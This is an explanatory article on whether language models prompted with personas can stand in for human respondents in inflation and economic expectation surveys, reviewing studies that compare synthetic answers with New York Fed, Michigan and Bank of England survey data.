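# Can language models stand in for human respondents in expectation surveys?

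## What expectation surveys measure and how a model answers one

Expectation surveys regularly ask people to forecast prices, the economy, their own firm or the markets. Central banks, universities and investor associations run them, and economists use the answers to measure beliefs they cannot observe directly. Since 2023, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, instructing the model each time to answer as a particular person would. Some think these synthetic respondents can stand in for people, while others find that a model reproduces little more than one average person, however many people it plays. More recent studies report better results when the model starts from a real person's earlier answers.

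### Why central banks and firms ask

Central banks care about expectations because people act on them. Someone who expects prices to rise may buy a car sooner or hold out for higher pay, and when enough people do so, prices rise. Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2004 that "an essential prerequisite to controlling inflation is to control inflation expectations". *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) cites that remark in explaining why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York built its own survey. Policymakers want long-run expectations to stay anchored, meaning close to the inflation target even when current inflation fluctuates.

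The Bank of England follows the British public's inflation expectations for signs that price pressures are becoming embedded, although the public predicts inflation poorly, Andy Bruce reported for Reuters in March 2026. Accurate forecasts are not the purpose of these surveys, so a model that forecast inflation better than households do would be a worse substitute for them.

Firms want expectation surveys to warn them when many families are turning pessimistic, because those families tend to put off buying homes, cars and appliances at the same time. The University of Michigan's *Survey Description* gives the stock market crash of October 1987 as an example of when asking consumers was useful. Analysts feared a collapse in confidence, but consumers expected only limited damage to their own finances.

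Six surveys matter most here:

- The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations began in June 2013. Each month about 1,300 household heads answer online, and each of them stays in the panel for up to twelve months.
- The University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers date from 1946 and now comprise about 1,000 interviews a month, with some 50 core questions. The university moved from telephone to web interviews during 2024, as it explained in *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024).
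- The Inflation Attitudes Survey is quarterly. The polling company Ipsos conducts it for the Bank of England (2026), with a quota sample of UK residents aged 16 to 75. The move from face-to-face to online interviews in May 2020 broke the series.
- The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects quarterly predictions from people who forecast for a living. The panel is small: 37 forecasters answered for the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026).
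- The CFO Survey, a joint project of Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, puts quarterly questions to corporate finance chiefs about their own firms and the wider economy.
- The American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) polls its members every week on whether stock prices will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next six months.

Small choices of wording change what these surveys measure. The New York Fed first asks whether there will be inflation or deflation over the next twelve months, then asks for the rate. Michigan asks whether "prices in general" will go up, go down or stay where they are. Armantier and colleagues prefer the word "inflation" because their earlier research found that, when asked about prices, some people think of particular things they buy, remember the most striking increases and give extreme answers. They also checked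 that the public knows the word, and 82% of 5,182 first-time respondents rated their understanding of it at 5 or more on a seven-point scale.

The New York Fed asks for probabilities too. Respondents divide 100% probability among ranges such as 2% to 4% or 12% and above, and the Fed's staff fit a curve to each person's answer and take its mean. The headline figure is the median of those means, according to the FAQ page for the New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)*. It can differ from the median of respondents' single best guesses, so anyone comparing a model with the survey has to specify which median they mean.

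### What people answer

In September 2026 the New York Fed's median one-year inflation expectation reached 3.9%, the highest since May 2023, according to Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026). Individual answers vary widely around the median. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) tabulates individual best guesses from June 2013 to December 2024. The mean one-year forecast was 5.89% and the median 3.5%. One forecast in ten was for prices to fall by 1% or more, and one in ten was for them to rise by 15% or more. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers differ, was 11.2 percentage points. That was after Rillo had moved the most extreme 1% of answers at each end to less extreme values, since the raw file included a forecast of 11,200%. Because the long upper tail lifts the mean well above the median, the New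 York Fed, which removes no outliers, publishes medians.

Even the median answer was too high, since the official US consumer price index rose by a little under 3% a year over the same period. In the Bank of England working paper *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) trace the usual upward bias to two habits that earlier researchers documented: households watch the prices of things they buy often, such as groceries, and they give more weight to price increases than to cuts. Respondents do not always overestimate inflation, however. In November 2022, near the peak of British inflation, respondents to the Inflation Attitudes Survey put the past year's inflation at about 8.7% on average, against an official 9.3%, partly because the highest answer on offer was "more than 15%".

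Some groups give higher answers than others. In Rillo's regression on the New York Fed data, which holds age, education and income equal, men's forecasts were 2.1 percentage points lower than women's. College graduates' forecasts were 3.6 points lower than those of people without any college education, and forecasts from households with incomes of $100,000 or more were 2.5 points lower than those from households under $50,000. Poorer households face somewhat higher inflation, since food and energy take a larger share of their budgets. Anesti and colleagues cite an estimated inflation difference of 0.6 points between US households below $20,000 and those above $100,000, which would explain only part of the gap in forecasts. The patterns also don't hold in every wave. In the British survey of February 2023, women and men gave nearly identical estimates of current inflation, while people aged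 65 to 75 answered almost five points higher than those aged 16 to 24.

All these traits together explain little. Age, education, income and sex account for 4.1% of the variation in the New York Fed's inflation answers. What matters far more is who is answering. Rillo measured this by describing each answer as a sum of three parts,

B(i,t) = ψ(i) + χ(t) + ε(i,t),

where B is the forecast of person i in month t, ψ is that person's usual level, χ is whatever moves everybody in that month, and ε is the remainder. Among people who answered at least five times, the month alone explained 1.8% of the variation and the person alone 47.2%. A respondent who expects 10% inflation in March will probably give another high number in September, and the disagreement visible over eleven years is nearly all present within any single month.

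Many respondents give the same answer from one survey to the next. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict the answers of individual households. On questions about the chances of events such as losing a job or moving home, respondents repeated their previous answer exactly in 26.9% of cases. But about half the variation in Rillo's inflation data is due to neither the person nor the month, and people also change their minds, or their guesses, in ways that no survey record explains.

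### From a prompt to a data point

Two 2023 papers established the idea of using a language model as a research subject. Both used OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now long out of date. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, by the economist John Horton, coined the name "homo silicus" for a model that a researcher assigns money, information and preferences, like the imaginary consumer in economic theory, and then observes making choices. Horton reran classic experiments in behavioural economics on the model. In one, about whether a shop may fairly charge more for snow shovels after a storm, the answers shifted with the political views assigned in the prompt. *Out of One, Many*, by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, turned the characteristics of each real participant in large US political surveys into a short first-person description and had GPT-3 complete it. The paper reported that the model's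 answers about votes and attitudes followed the patterns of the corresponding groups. Economists soon applied the method to expectations. One of the first examples was Leland Bybee's simulated survey, which gave a model news articles.

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, so the probabilities reflect what people have tended to write. They then train it further on requests paired with good replies, a step called instruction tuning, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have just continued the text. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff.

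Anesti and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, because its stated training cutoff of September 2021 came before British inflation surged, and they wanted its answers for November 2022 and February 2023. A model with a later cutoff might draw on training data about the surge. Researchers call this leakage, and some try to prevent it with a date restriction, an instruction to ignore everything after a given day.

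They first wrote a persona, a description of one person, for each of the 4,472 people in the February 2023 wave, using the survey's own records. Their example is a man aged 16 to 24 who lives in the Midlands, is upper-middle class, works, earns more than £45,000, has A-levels (the exams at the end of English secondary school) but no degree, and rents a house. They give the model a standing instruction to pretend to be the person described.

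The prompt then gives economic information. For February 2023, it lists recent inflation of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafés, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. Each figure is an average over the three months before the survey, which approximates what a real respondent could have noticed by then. Rillo, who simulated the New York Fed panel, instead gave most personas a randomly drawn local news article from the same month and the same or a neighbouring area.

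The model then receives a question, in the survey's own terms, about how prices have changed over the last twelve months. It must choose one option, without explanation, from a list that runs in steps from a fall to a rise of more than 15%. Because models are sensitive to the order of options, Anesti and colleagues reshuffled the list for every synthetic respondent. A jumbled list of percentages is harder for people to read, but it prevents a preference for whichever option comes first from being mistaken for a belief about inflation.

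The researchers send one such prompt per person until they have a complete synthetic wave. How much luck enters each answer depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. If the model gives option k a score z(k), the probability of picking it at temperature T is

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

with the sum running over all the options j. Suppose one option scores a single unit above another. At a temperature of 1 it is 2.7 times as likely to come up, at 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 1.5 only 1.9 times. At zero the top-scoring option wins every time, so two synthetic respondents can differ only because their prompts differ. At higher settings some of the spread between them is chance and has nothing to do with the people described. Anesti and colleagues tried seven temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Above that the model often returned random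 strings.

Researchers then convert each answer to a number. For both people and the model, "risen by 13-14%" becomes 13.5 and "risen by more than 15%" becomes 15.5, so a guess of 30% counts the same as a guess of 16%. Some replies fit none of the options. In the February 2023 wave, 13 synthetic respondents gave no usable answer about current inflation at a temperature of 1.5, and 102 gave none about inflation five years ahead. Finally, the researchers apply survey weights to make the sample representative of the UK population, and can then compare the synthetic wave with the human one.

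### Four levels of match

A synthetic wave can resemble a human one at four levels, and a match at one level guarantees little about the others.

To assess averages over time, researchers compute the mean or median synthetic answer for each survey wave and compare it with the human mean or median. They often report the correlation between the two series, which measures whether they rise and fall together but ignores any constant gap. A model whose average was always three points too high would therefore have a correlation of 1.

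The distribution of answers in one wave is a harder test. The New York Fed measures disagreement as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A common measure for models is the disagreement ratio, the standard deviation of the synthetic answers in a wave divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread. If every synthetic respondent had answered 3.5% throughout 2013 to 2024, the median would have matched Rillo's figure for people exactly, but the ratio would have been zero. Models' answers do tend to vary less than people's, which is called collapse, partly because training rewards the typical continuation of a text. Even when the ratio is 1, the shape of the distribution can be wrong. For example, the answers may be spread evenly around the middle, without the long tail of people who expect 15% or more.

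A model can match the mean and the distribution of human answers perfectly and still get the differences between groups wrong. If the real answers from one wave were shuffled at random among the same respondents, the mean and the distribution would stay the same, but the gap between women and men would disappear. To test for this, researchers run the same regression on human and synthetic answers and compare the size of the coefficients as well as their sign. A model whose men answer 0.1 points below its women gets the direction right but misses nearly all of the 2.1-point difference in the New York Fed data.

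Predicting a single individual's answers is the hardest test. Researchers pair each person with a synthetic respondent built from that person's description and check whether the two answers correlate. Rillo's 4.1% implies that a forecaster who knew only age, education, income and sex, and used them as well as a linear regression can, would make guesses that correlate with people's actual answers at only about 0.2. The person's own usual level explains more than ten times as much of the variation, although this is somewhat overstated because Rillo computed the level from the same answers it explains. A model can use that level only if the prompt contains the person's respondent history, meaning their earlier answers to the same survey. The simple benchmark for such a model is the forecast that the person will repeat their last answer. Huang and colleagues score numerical predictions by dividing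 the model's total error by the error of that forecast, so a result below 1 is an improvement.

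## The case that models can stand in for respondents

The economists most confident in synthetic respondents argue mainly that models' average answers follow those of real surveys, and that models revise their forecasts much as people do when given the latest inflation figure. Models also reproduce some known patterns among households, such as higher forecasts from poorer people. Each answer costs less than a cent.

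Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) make this case most fully in *LLM Survey Framework*. They call model surveys a complement to human ones, but also think models can do things no human survey can. A researcher can run a model survey for a past year such as 1996, ask the same respondents again every month without losing any of them, and get a written reason with every answer.

### Averages that follow the survey

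Wu and colleagues took 200 respondents from the New York Fed's survey and wrote a persona for each, giving age, sex, marital status, education, income band and state. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, answered for all of them. The prompt set a survey date and instructed the model to ignore later events and official statistics and to answer "as a typical person might". The model then wrote out its reasoning and divided 100% probability among ranges of inflation, as the New York Fed's respondents do.

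The model's median answer rose and fell with the human median from quarter to quarter by about the same amount, but ran a little over half a point lower. A line fitted through the two series has a slope of 1.05 and an intercept of −0.86, which puts the model at about 2.3% when the human median was 3% and at about 5.4% when it was 6%. For the years before the New York Fed's survey began, Wu and colleagues used the Michigan survey, which asks for a single number and not for probabilities. Even so, the average answers of the model and of Michigan's respondents correlate at 0.84 over the whole period from 1990 to 2023.

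GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024, so some of the match could be leakage. But Anesti and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which could not have known of the British inflation surge, also tracked the British survey's averages at short horizons.

This is the easiest of the four levels of match to reach, and the instruction to answer as a typical person directly targets it. Wu and colleagues do not compare the spread of the model's answers with that of people's answers.

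### Measuring a reaction to news

The main test is an experiment in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed American households in ten waves between 2018 and 2023, typically with 15,000 to 20,000 households per wave. The researchers first asked households for an inflation forecast, the prior. They then told randomly chosen households either the past year's inflation, the Federal Reserve's 2% target or the Fed's own inflation forecast, and gave a control group no information. Finally, they asked everyone for a new forecast, the posterior.

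The analysis measures how far the second forecast still depends on the first:

posterior = α + β × prior + δ × I + γ × (I × prior) + error,

where I is 1 for a household that received the fact and 0 for one in the control group. The slope β shows how closely second answers follow first answers when nobody has learned anything. For informed households the slope is β + γ, so a negative γ means that they relied less on what they had believed before.

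In the spring of 2018 the control group's slope was 0.85 and the slope in each informed group was about 0.2. If two households first forecast 2% and 8%, their second forecasts would differ by about 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 points without new information, and by about 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points after both had seen the fact. The information therefore removed about three quarters of the 5.1-point gap. Weber and colleagues express this as the scaled slope, γ/β, which here is (0.2 − 0.85)/0.85 = −0.76. It is −1 if people drop their earlier belief entirely and 0 if the fact changes nothing. They divide by β because the control group's slope is seldom exactly 1, since the first question asks for probabilities and the second for a single number.

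Their theory also explains why the scaled slope should change with the economy. For a household that has not yet seen the fact,

γ/β = −V/(V + σ²),

where V is the household's uncertainty about inflation and σ² is the amount of noise it sees in the fact. If V is three times σ², the scaled slope is −0.75. For a household that already knew the fact it is zero. When inflation rises and people start following the news, more of them already know the figure, and the average scaled slope should move towards zero. Weber and colleagues found that it did. American households responded strongly in 2018 and 2019 and much less after inflation took off in 2021.

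### The replication

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same questions and facts as people in each wave, with the same 200 personas in every group. The model showed the same broad pattern as people, with large reactions in 2018 and 2019 that shrank towards zero by late 2022. The correlation between the scaled slopes and the inflation rate at the time was 0.79 for the model and 0.57 for people. A positive correlation means that reactions weakened as inflation rose. Wu and colleagues describe the model's estimates as often cleaner than the human ones.

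They also correlated the model's slopes directly with the human slopes, and repeated the whole exercise with 200 new personas and with GPT-5.

| Correlation | Past inflation | Fed target | Fed forecast | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of waves with this fact | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 in total |
| People's slopes with inflation | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1's slopes with inflation | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
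| GPT-4.1, new personas, with inflation | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5's slopes with inflation | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1's slopes with people's | 0.62 | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1, new personas, with people's | 0.54 | 0.38 | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5's slopes with people's | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.44 | 0.26 |

The model matches people much less well when their slopes are compared directly than when each set is compared with inflation. Both sets of slopes move towards zero as inflation rises, but apart from that shared trend, the model often did not react unusually strongly in the waves when people did. For the Fed forecast, the relationship between the two was slightly negative.

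Correlations also don't show how the model's slopes differ in size from people's. The paper's charts plot people's slopes on a scale from −1 to −0.2, while the model's scale runs from −0.6 to 0 for past inflation and from −0.4 to 0.6 for the Fed forecast. So the model generally moved less than people did. In some waves its scaled slope was above zero, meaning that agents who had seen the Fed's forecast stuck to their earlier answers more closely than agents who had seen nothing, a result that is impossible in Weber and colleagues' theory.

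### Is the human survey too noisy?

Wu and colleagues suggest that the weaker human correlations, and the negative one for the Fed forecast, probably reflect sampling noise in the human survey. This explanation has some merit, because the Fed-forecast comparison uses only six waves, and a correlation of −0.24 across six points is statistically compatible with anything from about −0.9 to 0.7. The negative correlation therefore doesn't establish that models react to Fed forecasts in the opposite way to people.

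Noise in the households' answers is unlikely to have been large. If a wave of 15,000 households splits evenly into four groups, each group has 3,750, compared with 200 synthetic respondents per group in the replication. If answers varied equally, the synthetic groups would have more than four times the sampling error. People's answers vary more, which offsets part of the households' advantage. But noise large enough to ruin the result for the Fed forecast should also have damaged the result for the Fed target, which was included in all six waves with the forecast. For the target, people's slopes followed inflation more closely than the model's did, at 0.87 compared with 0.73.

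In the reruns, two draws of 200 personas gave GPT-4.1 slopes that correlate with each other at 0.77, so the model's results contain some noise. If the model's true slopes and people's true slopes were identical, and only noise lowered the measured correlation to 0.31, then real signal would account for roughly 0.31²/0.77, or one eighth, of the variance in the human slopes. Slopes that noisy should correlate with inflation, or anything else, at no more than 0.35, the square root of one eighth. The human slopes correlate with inflation at 0.57. With only 23 points, these figures are all uncertain, but they suggest that noise accounts for part of the gap and a real difference between the model and the public accounts for the rest.

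The reruns also weaken the claim that model results are cleaner than people's. With new personas, the models' pooled correlation with inflation fell from 0.79 to 0.53, and with GPT-5 it was 0.59, compared with 0.57 for human respondents.

Weber and colleagues offer a more interesting explanation of why people might differ. As prices rose, households reacted much less to being told the past inflation rate, but their reactions to being told the Fed's target weakened less. The researchers infer that households learned about inflation faster than they learned about monetary policy. The same could hold for the Fed's forecast. In the third quarter of 2022, some households in the experiment were told that inflation over the past year had been 8.5%, which they could hardly have missed, and others that the Fed forecast 2.6%, which many had probably never heard. A model trained on financial news may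 not reproduce these differences in what households know.

### Going back to 1990 and forward a year

Wu and colleagues then extended the experiment to 51 waves from 1990 to 2023. They first checked that the model, when told to answer as of an earlier date, answered that it had no information about later events such as the September 11 attacks. They ran the survey once a year in calm periods and every quarter in 2008–2009 and 2021–2023. The survey includes the Fed's inflation target from 2012, when the Fed first announced one, and the Fed's forecast from 2015. Over this longer period, the scaled slopes correlate with inflation at 0.61 for past inflation and 0.76 for the Fed forecast, but at only 0.18 for the target. Wu and colleagues guess that the model already has the information that the target is always 2%, so providing it adds little.

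No human experiment of this kind exists for most of those years, so the extension can be checked against people only through the Michigan averages. It is a prediction of what Weber and colleagues would have found in, say, 1996, and its credibility depends on how closely the model's results match the human results in the ten waves that have both.

Wu and colleagues drew a possible explanation for why reactions weaken from the written reasons, which they sorted into categories with the help of a model. In the second quarter of 2018, when inflation was low, 90% of the explanations treated inflation as normal. None did in the last quarter of 2022, when 68% expected it to come back down from an unusual level. References to personal experience, such as grocery or petrol prices, rose from 30% to 54%. Wu and colleagues conclude that when inflation is high, people expect a return to normal and trust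 their own shopping more, so they give less weight to a new figure. This is a sensible hypothesis about people, but the evidence for it is thin, because the model has no shopping experience and the study does not compare the model's explanations with reasons that real respondents gave.

They also followed the synthetic respondents for a year after the 2018 wave, asking for a new forecast each month with a prompt that began "It is now" and gave the date. The effect of having seen the past inflation rate halved after three months, was no longer statistically significant after six and vanished within about a year. The three-month and six-month results agree with follow-ups of real households, though Weber and colleagues did only one follow-up, at three months. Real people forget or hear newer news, but the synthetic respondents keep their earlier questions in memory, so the fading is better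 understood as the model's prediction of how people's beliefs change. That prediction was right at the points where anyone had measured those changes.

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that would be impossible with people. They gave the model the inflation rate for the survey month, which the government would not publish until the following month. The resulting slopes had a correlation of 0.54 with those from the ordinary version, and their correlation with inflation stayed at 0.61. Inflation changes slowly, so the unpublished figure was usually close to the latest published one.

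### What the saving buys

With GPT-4.1, a synthetic respondent who answers before and after the fact costs about 0.6 cents. Wu and colleagues put this at one thousandth of the price of a respondent in an online panel, which they say is usually $1 to $5. Their ratio is about right at $5, but at $1 it is nearer one in 170. They told a European Central Bank conference in March 2026 that the whole replication cost $40, compared with $150,000 to $1 million for the human experiment.

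Part of this saving comes from asking far fewer respondents. The replication needed 33 groups of 200, or 6,600 answers, while ten human waves needed at least 150,000. Wu and colleagues justify the small sample by noting that every group contains the same personas, so no group is older or richer than another by chance. They prove that using the same personas never makes an estimate less precise. But the gain in precision equals the variation between types of persona, and Rillo found that such traits explain only about 4% of the variation among real respondents. The drop from 0.79 to 0.53 with a second set of personas suggests that 200 is too few for some purposes.

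A thousand more synthetic respondents cost $6, so chance error is cheap to reduce. A larger sample does not, however, correct systematic differences between the model and the public. The low price is therefore most useful in preparing a survey. A researcher can try twenty versions of a question on a model, then pay people to answer the best two.

### Different models, different publics

Wu and colleagues relied on OpenAI's models. *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026) compared seven models from four developers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered as 7,580 people who had taken part in the New York Fed's survey since 2020. The experiment ran in April 2025 and gave the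 models economic figures from March 2025, which was later than any of their training data, so none could have memorised them.

Before receiving any information, the models gave average one-year inflation forecasts ranging from 2.0% for GPT-4.1 to 4.0% for GPT-4o-mini, when the New York Fed's median was 3.6%. The choice of model would have determined whether a researcher found the public calm or worried about inflation. Like real households, six of the seven models forecast higher inflation for the next year than for three years ahead.

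Within each model, synthetic respondents agreed with one another far more than people do. When Zarifhonarvar asked for a single best guess, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points for every model except DeepSeek-V3, where a few absurd answers raised it to 37. Rillo found a standard deviation of 11.2 among people, so a typical disagreement ratio would be roughly 0.03 to 0.05, although the human data cover a longer period. The convergence that Zarifhonarvar reports after the models receive information came from a change in question format. The first question asked for probabilities and the second for a single number, and when Zarifhonarvar reversed the order for GPT-4o, the spread increased after the information.

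Personas mostly moved the answers in the right direction but by too little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's forecasts were 0.8 points higher for people with only a high-school education than for college graduates, and 0.7 points higher for households under $50,000 than for those over $100,000. The same gaps in the New York Fed data are about 3.6 and 2.5 points. GPT-4.1's gaps were 0.25 and 0.2, and Llama's income gap had the wrong sign. In an earlier pilot by Zarifhonarvar, adding a persona raised the average final one-year forecast from 3.4% to 4.1% but raised the standard deviation only from 0.69 to 0.78, so most of the small spread in forecasts did not come from the personas.

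These results cover averages, spread and, roughly, the differences between groups. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zarifhonarvar tested the hardest level, the individual. They did not check whether the synthetic version of a person gave an answer closer to that person's than to a stranger's, although the data existed. Both sets of personas describe real participants in the New York Fed's survey whose own forecasts are on file.

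Zarifhonarvar's nine information treatments included interest rates, mortgage rates, past inflation and official inflation forecasts. Forecasts generally had the strongest effect. GPT-4.1, which had started low, raised its one-year forecast by 0.5 points more than the control group when given inflation together with the official projections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started higher, ended 0.75 points below its control group. Both moved towards the official numbers. Mortgage rates, which had a larger effect on American households in a 2019 survey, hardly changed GPT-4.1's forecast.

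One treatment was a placebo, the growth of the US population, which is nearly irrelevant to inflation and should have left the scaled slope near zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scaled slope after the placebo was −0.54 (−0.35 divided by a control slope of 0.65), nearly as large as the −0.62 it showed after being told the current inflation rate. GPT-4.1's scaled slopes were −0.27 with the placebo and −0.32 with the inflation rate. Much of the apparent learning from the news may therefore be a response to receiving any extra sentence. Wu and colleagues had no placebo group, so their slopes could include the same effect.

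### Trying out central bank messages

Zarifhonarvar proposes that before publishing a statement, a central bank could test several versions on synthetic households to see which one moves expectations as intended. As a demonstration, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 18 messages that varied in tone, from tough on inflation ("hawkish") to supportive of growth ("dovish"), and in language (plain or technical), commitment (firm or conditional) and horizon (short or long). GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B then each read the messages in the role of the same 500 people.

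The two models gave conflicting results. A hawkish message in technical language lowered Llama's one-year inflation forecast by 1.0 point, while the plain-language version raised it by 0.2. Both versions lowered GPT-4.1's forecast, by 0.2 and 0.1. A dovish message in plain language, which might be expected to raise inflation forecasts, lowered Llama's by 0.9 and left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged. Across all 18 messages, the effects on the two models' one-year forecasts correlate at about −0.26, so a message that worked well on one model was, if anything, slightly less likely to work on the other.

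Zarifhonarvar proposes using several models and trusting a message more when they agree. Zarifhonarvar also estimated that lowering an official inflation projection by half a point would lower the models' one-year forecasts by 0.41 to 0.50 points. Few central bankers would expect the public to respond that strongly. Zarifhonarvar warns that models may exaggerate how well communication works, and recommends using them to generate hypotheses, not to replace household surveys. The 18 messages were never tested on a human sample, so we can't yet tell whether GPT-4.1 or Llama came closer to how the public would react.

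## The case that models answer as one average person

Synthetic respondents agree with one another far more than people do, and sceptics think this makes them unfit to replace a survey. They think a panel of synthetic respondents amounts to one representative agent, the single typical household that economists often use in place of millions to simplify a theory, answering hundreds of times under different personas. The panel's average can follow the public's because all its members react to the same news, but the age, sex and income in each persona hardly change the answer. Rillo makes this case in most detail for expectation surveys, in an unpublished paper from November 2025. The argument depends on whether the same respondents are always the pessimists.

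### Who stays pessimistic

Suppose three people forecast inflation in three consecutive months, and a model does the same for three personas with the same names.

| Inflation forecast (%) | January | February | March | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, survey | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben, survey | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Carla, survey | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Ana, model | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben, model | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
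| Carla, model | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Both panels contain the numbers from 1 to 9, so they have the same average (5) and standard deviation. But in the survey Carla is pessimistic every month, while in the model's panel everybody is calm in January and alarmed in March.

A variance decomposition quantifies this. The squared distances of the nine survey answers from their mean of 5 add up to 60. Replacing each answer with that person's average gives 54, so differences between people account for 54/60, or 90%, of the variation. Replacing each answer with that month's average (4, 5 or 6) gives 6, or 10%. In the model's panel, the month accounts for 90% and the person for 10%.

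### Two hundred personas, thirteen months

Rillo drew 200 personas from the New York Fed's survey and had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answer as each of them every month for thirteen months. The panel runs from June 2022 to June 2023 according to the charts, but a year later according to the notes under the tables. About 64% of the personas got a news article from their own area, 32% got one from a neighbouring area and the rest got none. The questions covered inflation and house prices over the next year.

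The month-to-month correlation between the model's average forecast and the human average was 0.76 for inflation and 0.47 for house prices, but the variation behind the model's averages and the human averages came from opposite sources. Rillo repeated the exercise with 70 personas on a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got a similar result.

| Share of variation explained (%) | Month alone | Person alone | Both |
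|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: people | 1.8 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Inflation: Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 6.0 | 42.9 |
| Inflation: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9 | 6.1 | 31.0 |
| House prices: people | 3.0 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| House prices: Llama 3 8B | 63.8 | 3.1 | 67.0 |
| House prices: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 5.6 | 63.6 |

The models' small person shares are mostly due to chance. Two hundred lists of thirteen random numbers will have slightly different averages, which the calculation counts as differences between persons. For the inflation forecasts, chance alone would give a person share of about 4.9% for Llama and 5.8% for Gemini, close to the 6.0% and 6.1% that Rillo measured. The synthetic persons were therefore hardly more consistent than if their names had been shuffled each month. Correcting for chance in the same way lowers the human figure from 47% to roughly 40%.

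These are shares of each panel's own variation, which was much larger for people. The standard errors in Rillo's regressions imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points for Llama's inflation forecasts and 11.2 for people's. Movements from month to month were therefore of similar size in both panels, a little over one point, but Llama's forecasts lacked nearly all the other variation in people's forecasts.

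The effects of age, education, income and sex were also too small.

| Difference in inflation forecast (percentage points) | People | Llama 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | −2.07 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| College graduates compared with people without any college | −3.63 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Income of $100,000 or more compared with under $50,000 | −2.47 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
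| Variation explained by all traits together | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Llama's gaps by sex and income were about a tenth the size of the human gaps, and education made no difference. For house prices, richer personas gave slightly higher forecasts than poorer ones, though the difference could have been due to chance. Richer people give clearly lower forecasts than poorer people.

Leakage might explain the lack of disagreement, since a model that remembers the actual inflation rate could give answers clustered around it. But Rillo included months after the end of Llama's training data and still found very little disagreement. The prompt is a more serious worry. Rillo told the model to answer "as a typical person might", the same wording that Wu and colleagues used, so some of the averageness came from the instruction. Rillo did not run the panel without it.

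### One average person for each profile

Olga Goldfayn-Frank of the Deutsche Bundesbank discussed Wu and colleagues' paper at the European Central Bank's forecasting conference in March 2026, and praised model surveys as a potentially powerful complement to human ones. But she pointed out that age, sex, education, marital status, income and location explain very little of why people disagree about inflation. Most of the disagreement comes from things that surveys seldom record, such as how closely people follow the news, where they get it and what they have lived through. A persona without this information cannot supply it to the model, so better prompts and larger models would not solve the problem.

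If the persona carries so little information, the model must draw its answer from elsewhere. Goldfayn-Frank suggested that the model maps the persona's traits to a "typical narrative" from its training text, and that this narrative may sound too much like an economist's.

Such narratives can also make personas matter too much. In the British survey, Anesti and colleagues found that personal traits explained 3% of the variation in people's one-year inflation expectations but 14% of the variation in GPT-3.5's, at a temperature of zero. The income effect was close to the human one. People earning more than £45,000 expected inflation 1.2 points lower than the poorest group did, and the model's personas expected it 0.85 points lower. The tenfold shortfall in Rillo's panel is therefore not universal. The model got the age pattern wrong, since people aged 65 to 75 expected inflation 1.2 points higher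 than those aged 16 to 24, while its older personas expected it 0.2 points lower. Correlations between people's answers and those of the personas built from them were only −0.01 to 0.07 at every horizon and at both temperatures that the researchers examined closely.

The largest test of this pattern is outside economics. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then compared the models' answers with the people's own on 15 questions about politics, trust, religion and similar subjects. The descriptions, which included each person's values as well as the usual traits, accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. Measured on the same scale, the variation they accounted for in the models' answers was 2.4 times as large for GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times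 as large for Gemini.

Suchecki and Florès also estimated the average answer of people who share a given description. The models' answers correlated with that average at 0.55 and 0.59, while real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44 because individuals differ from the average for their type. The models' answers correlated with those of the particular person behind the persona at 0.26 and 0.28. Asking the same persona again did not reproduce individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the description leaves unexplained.

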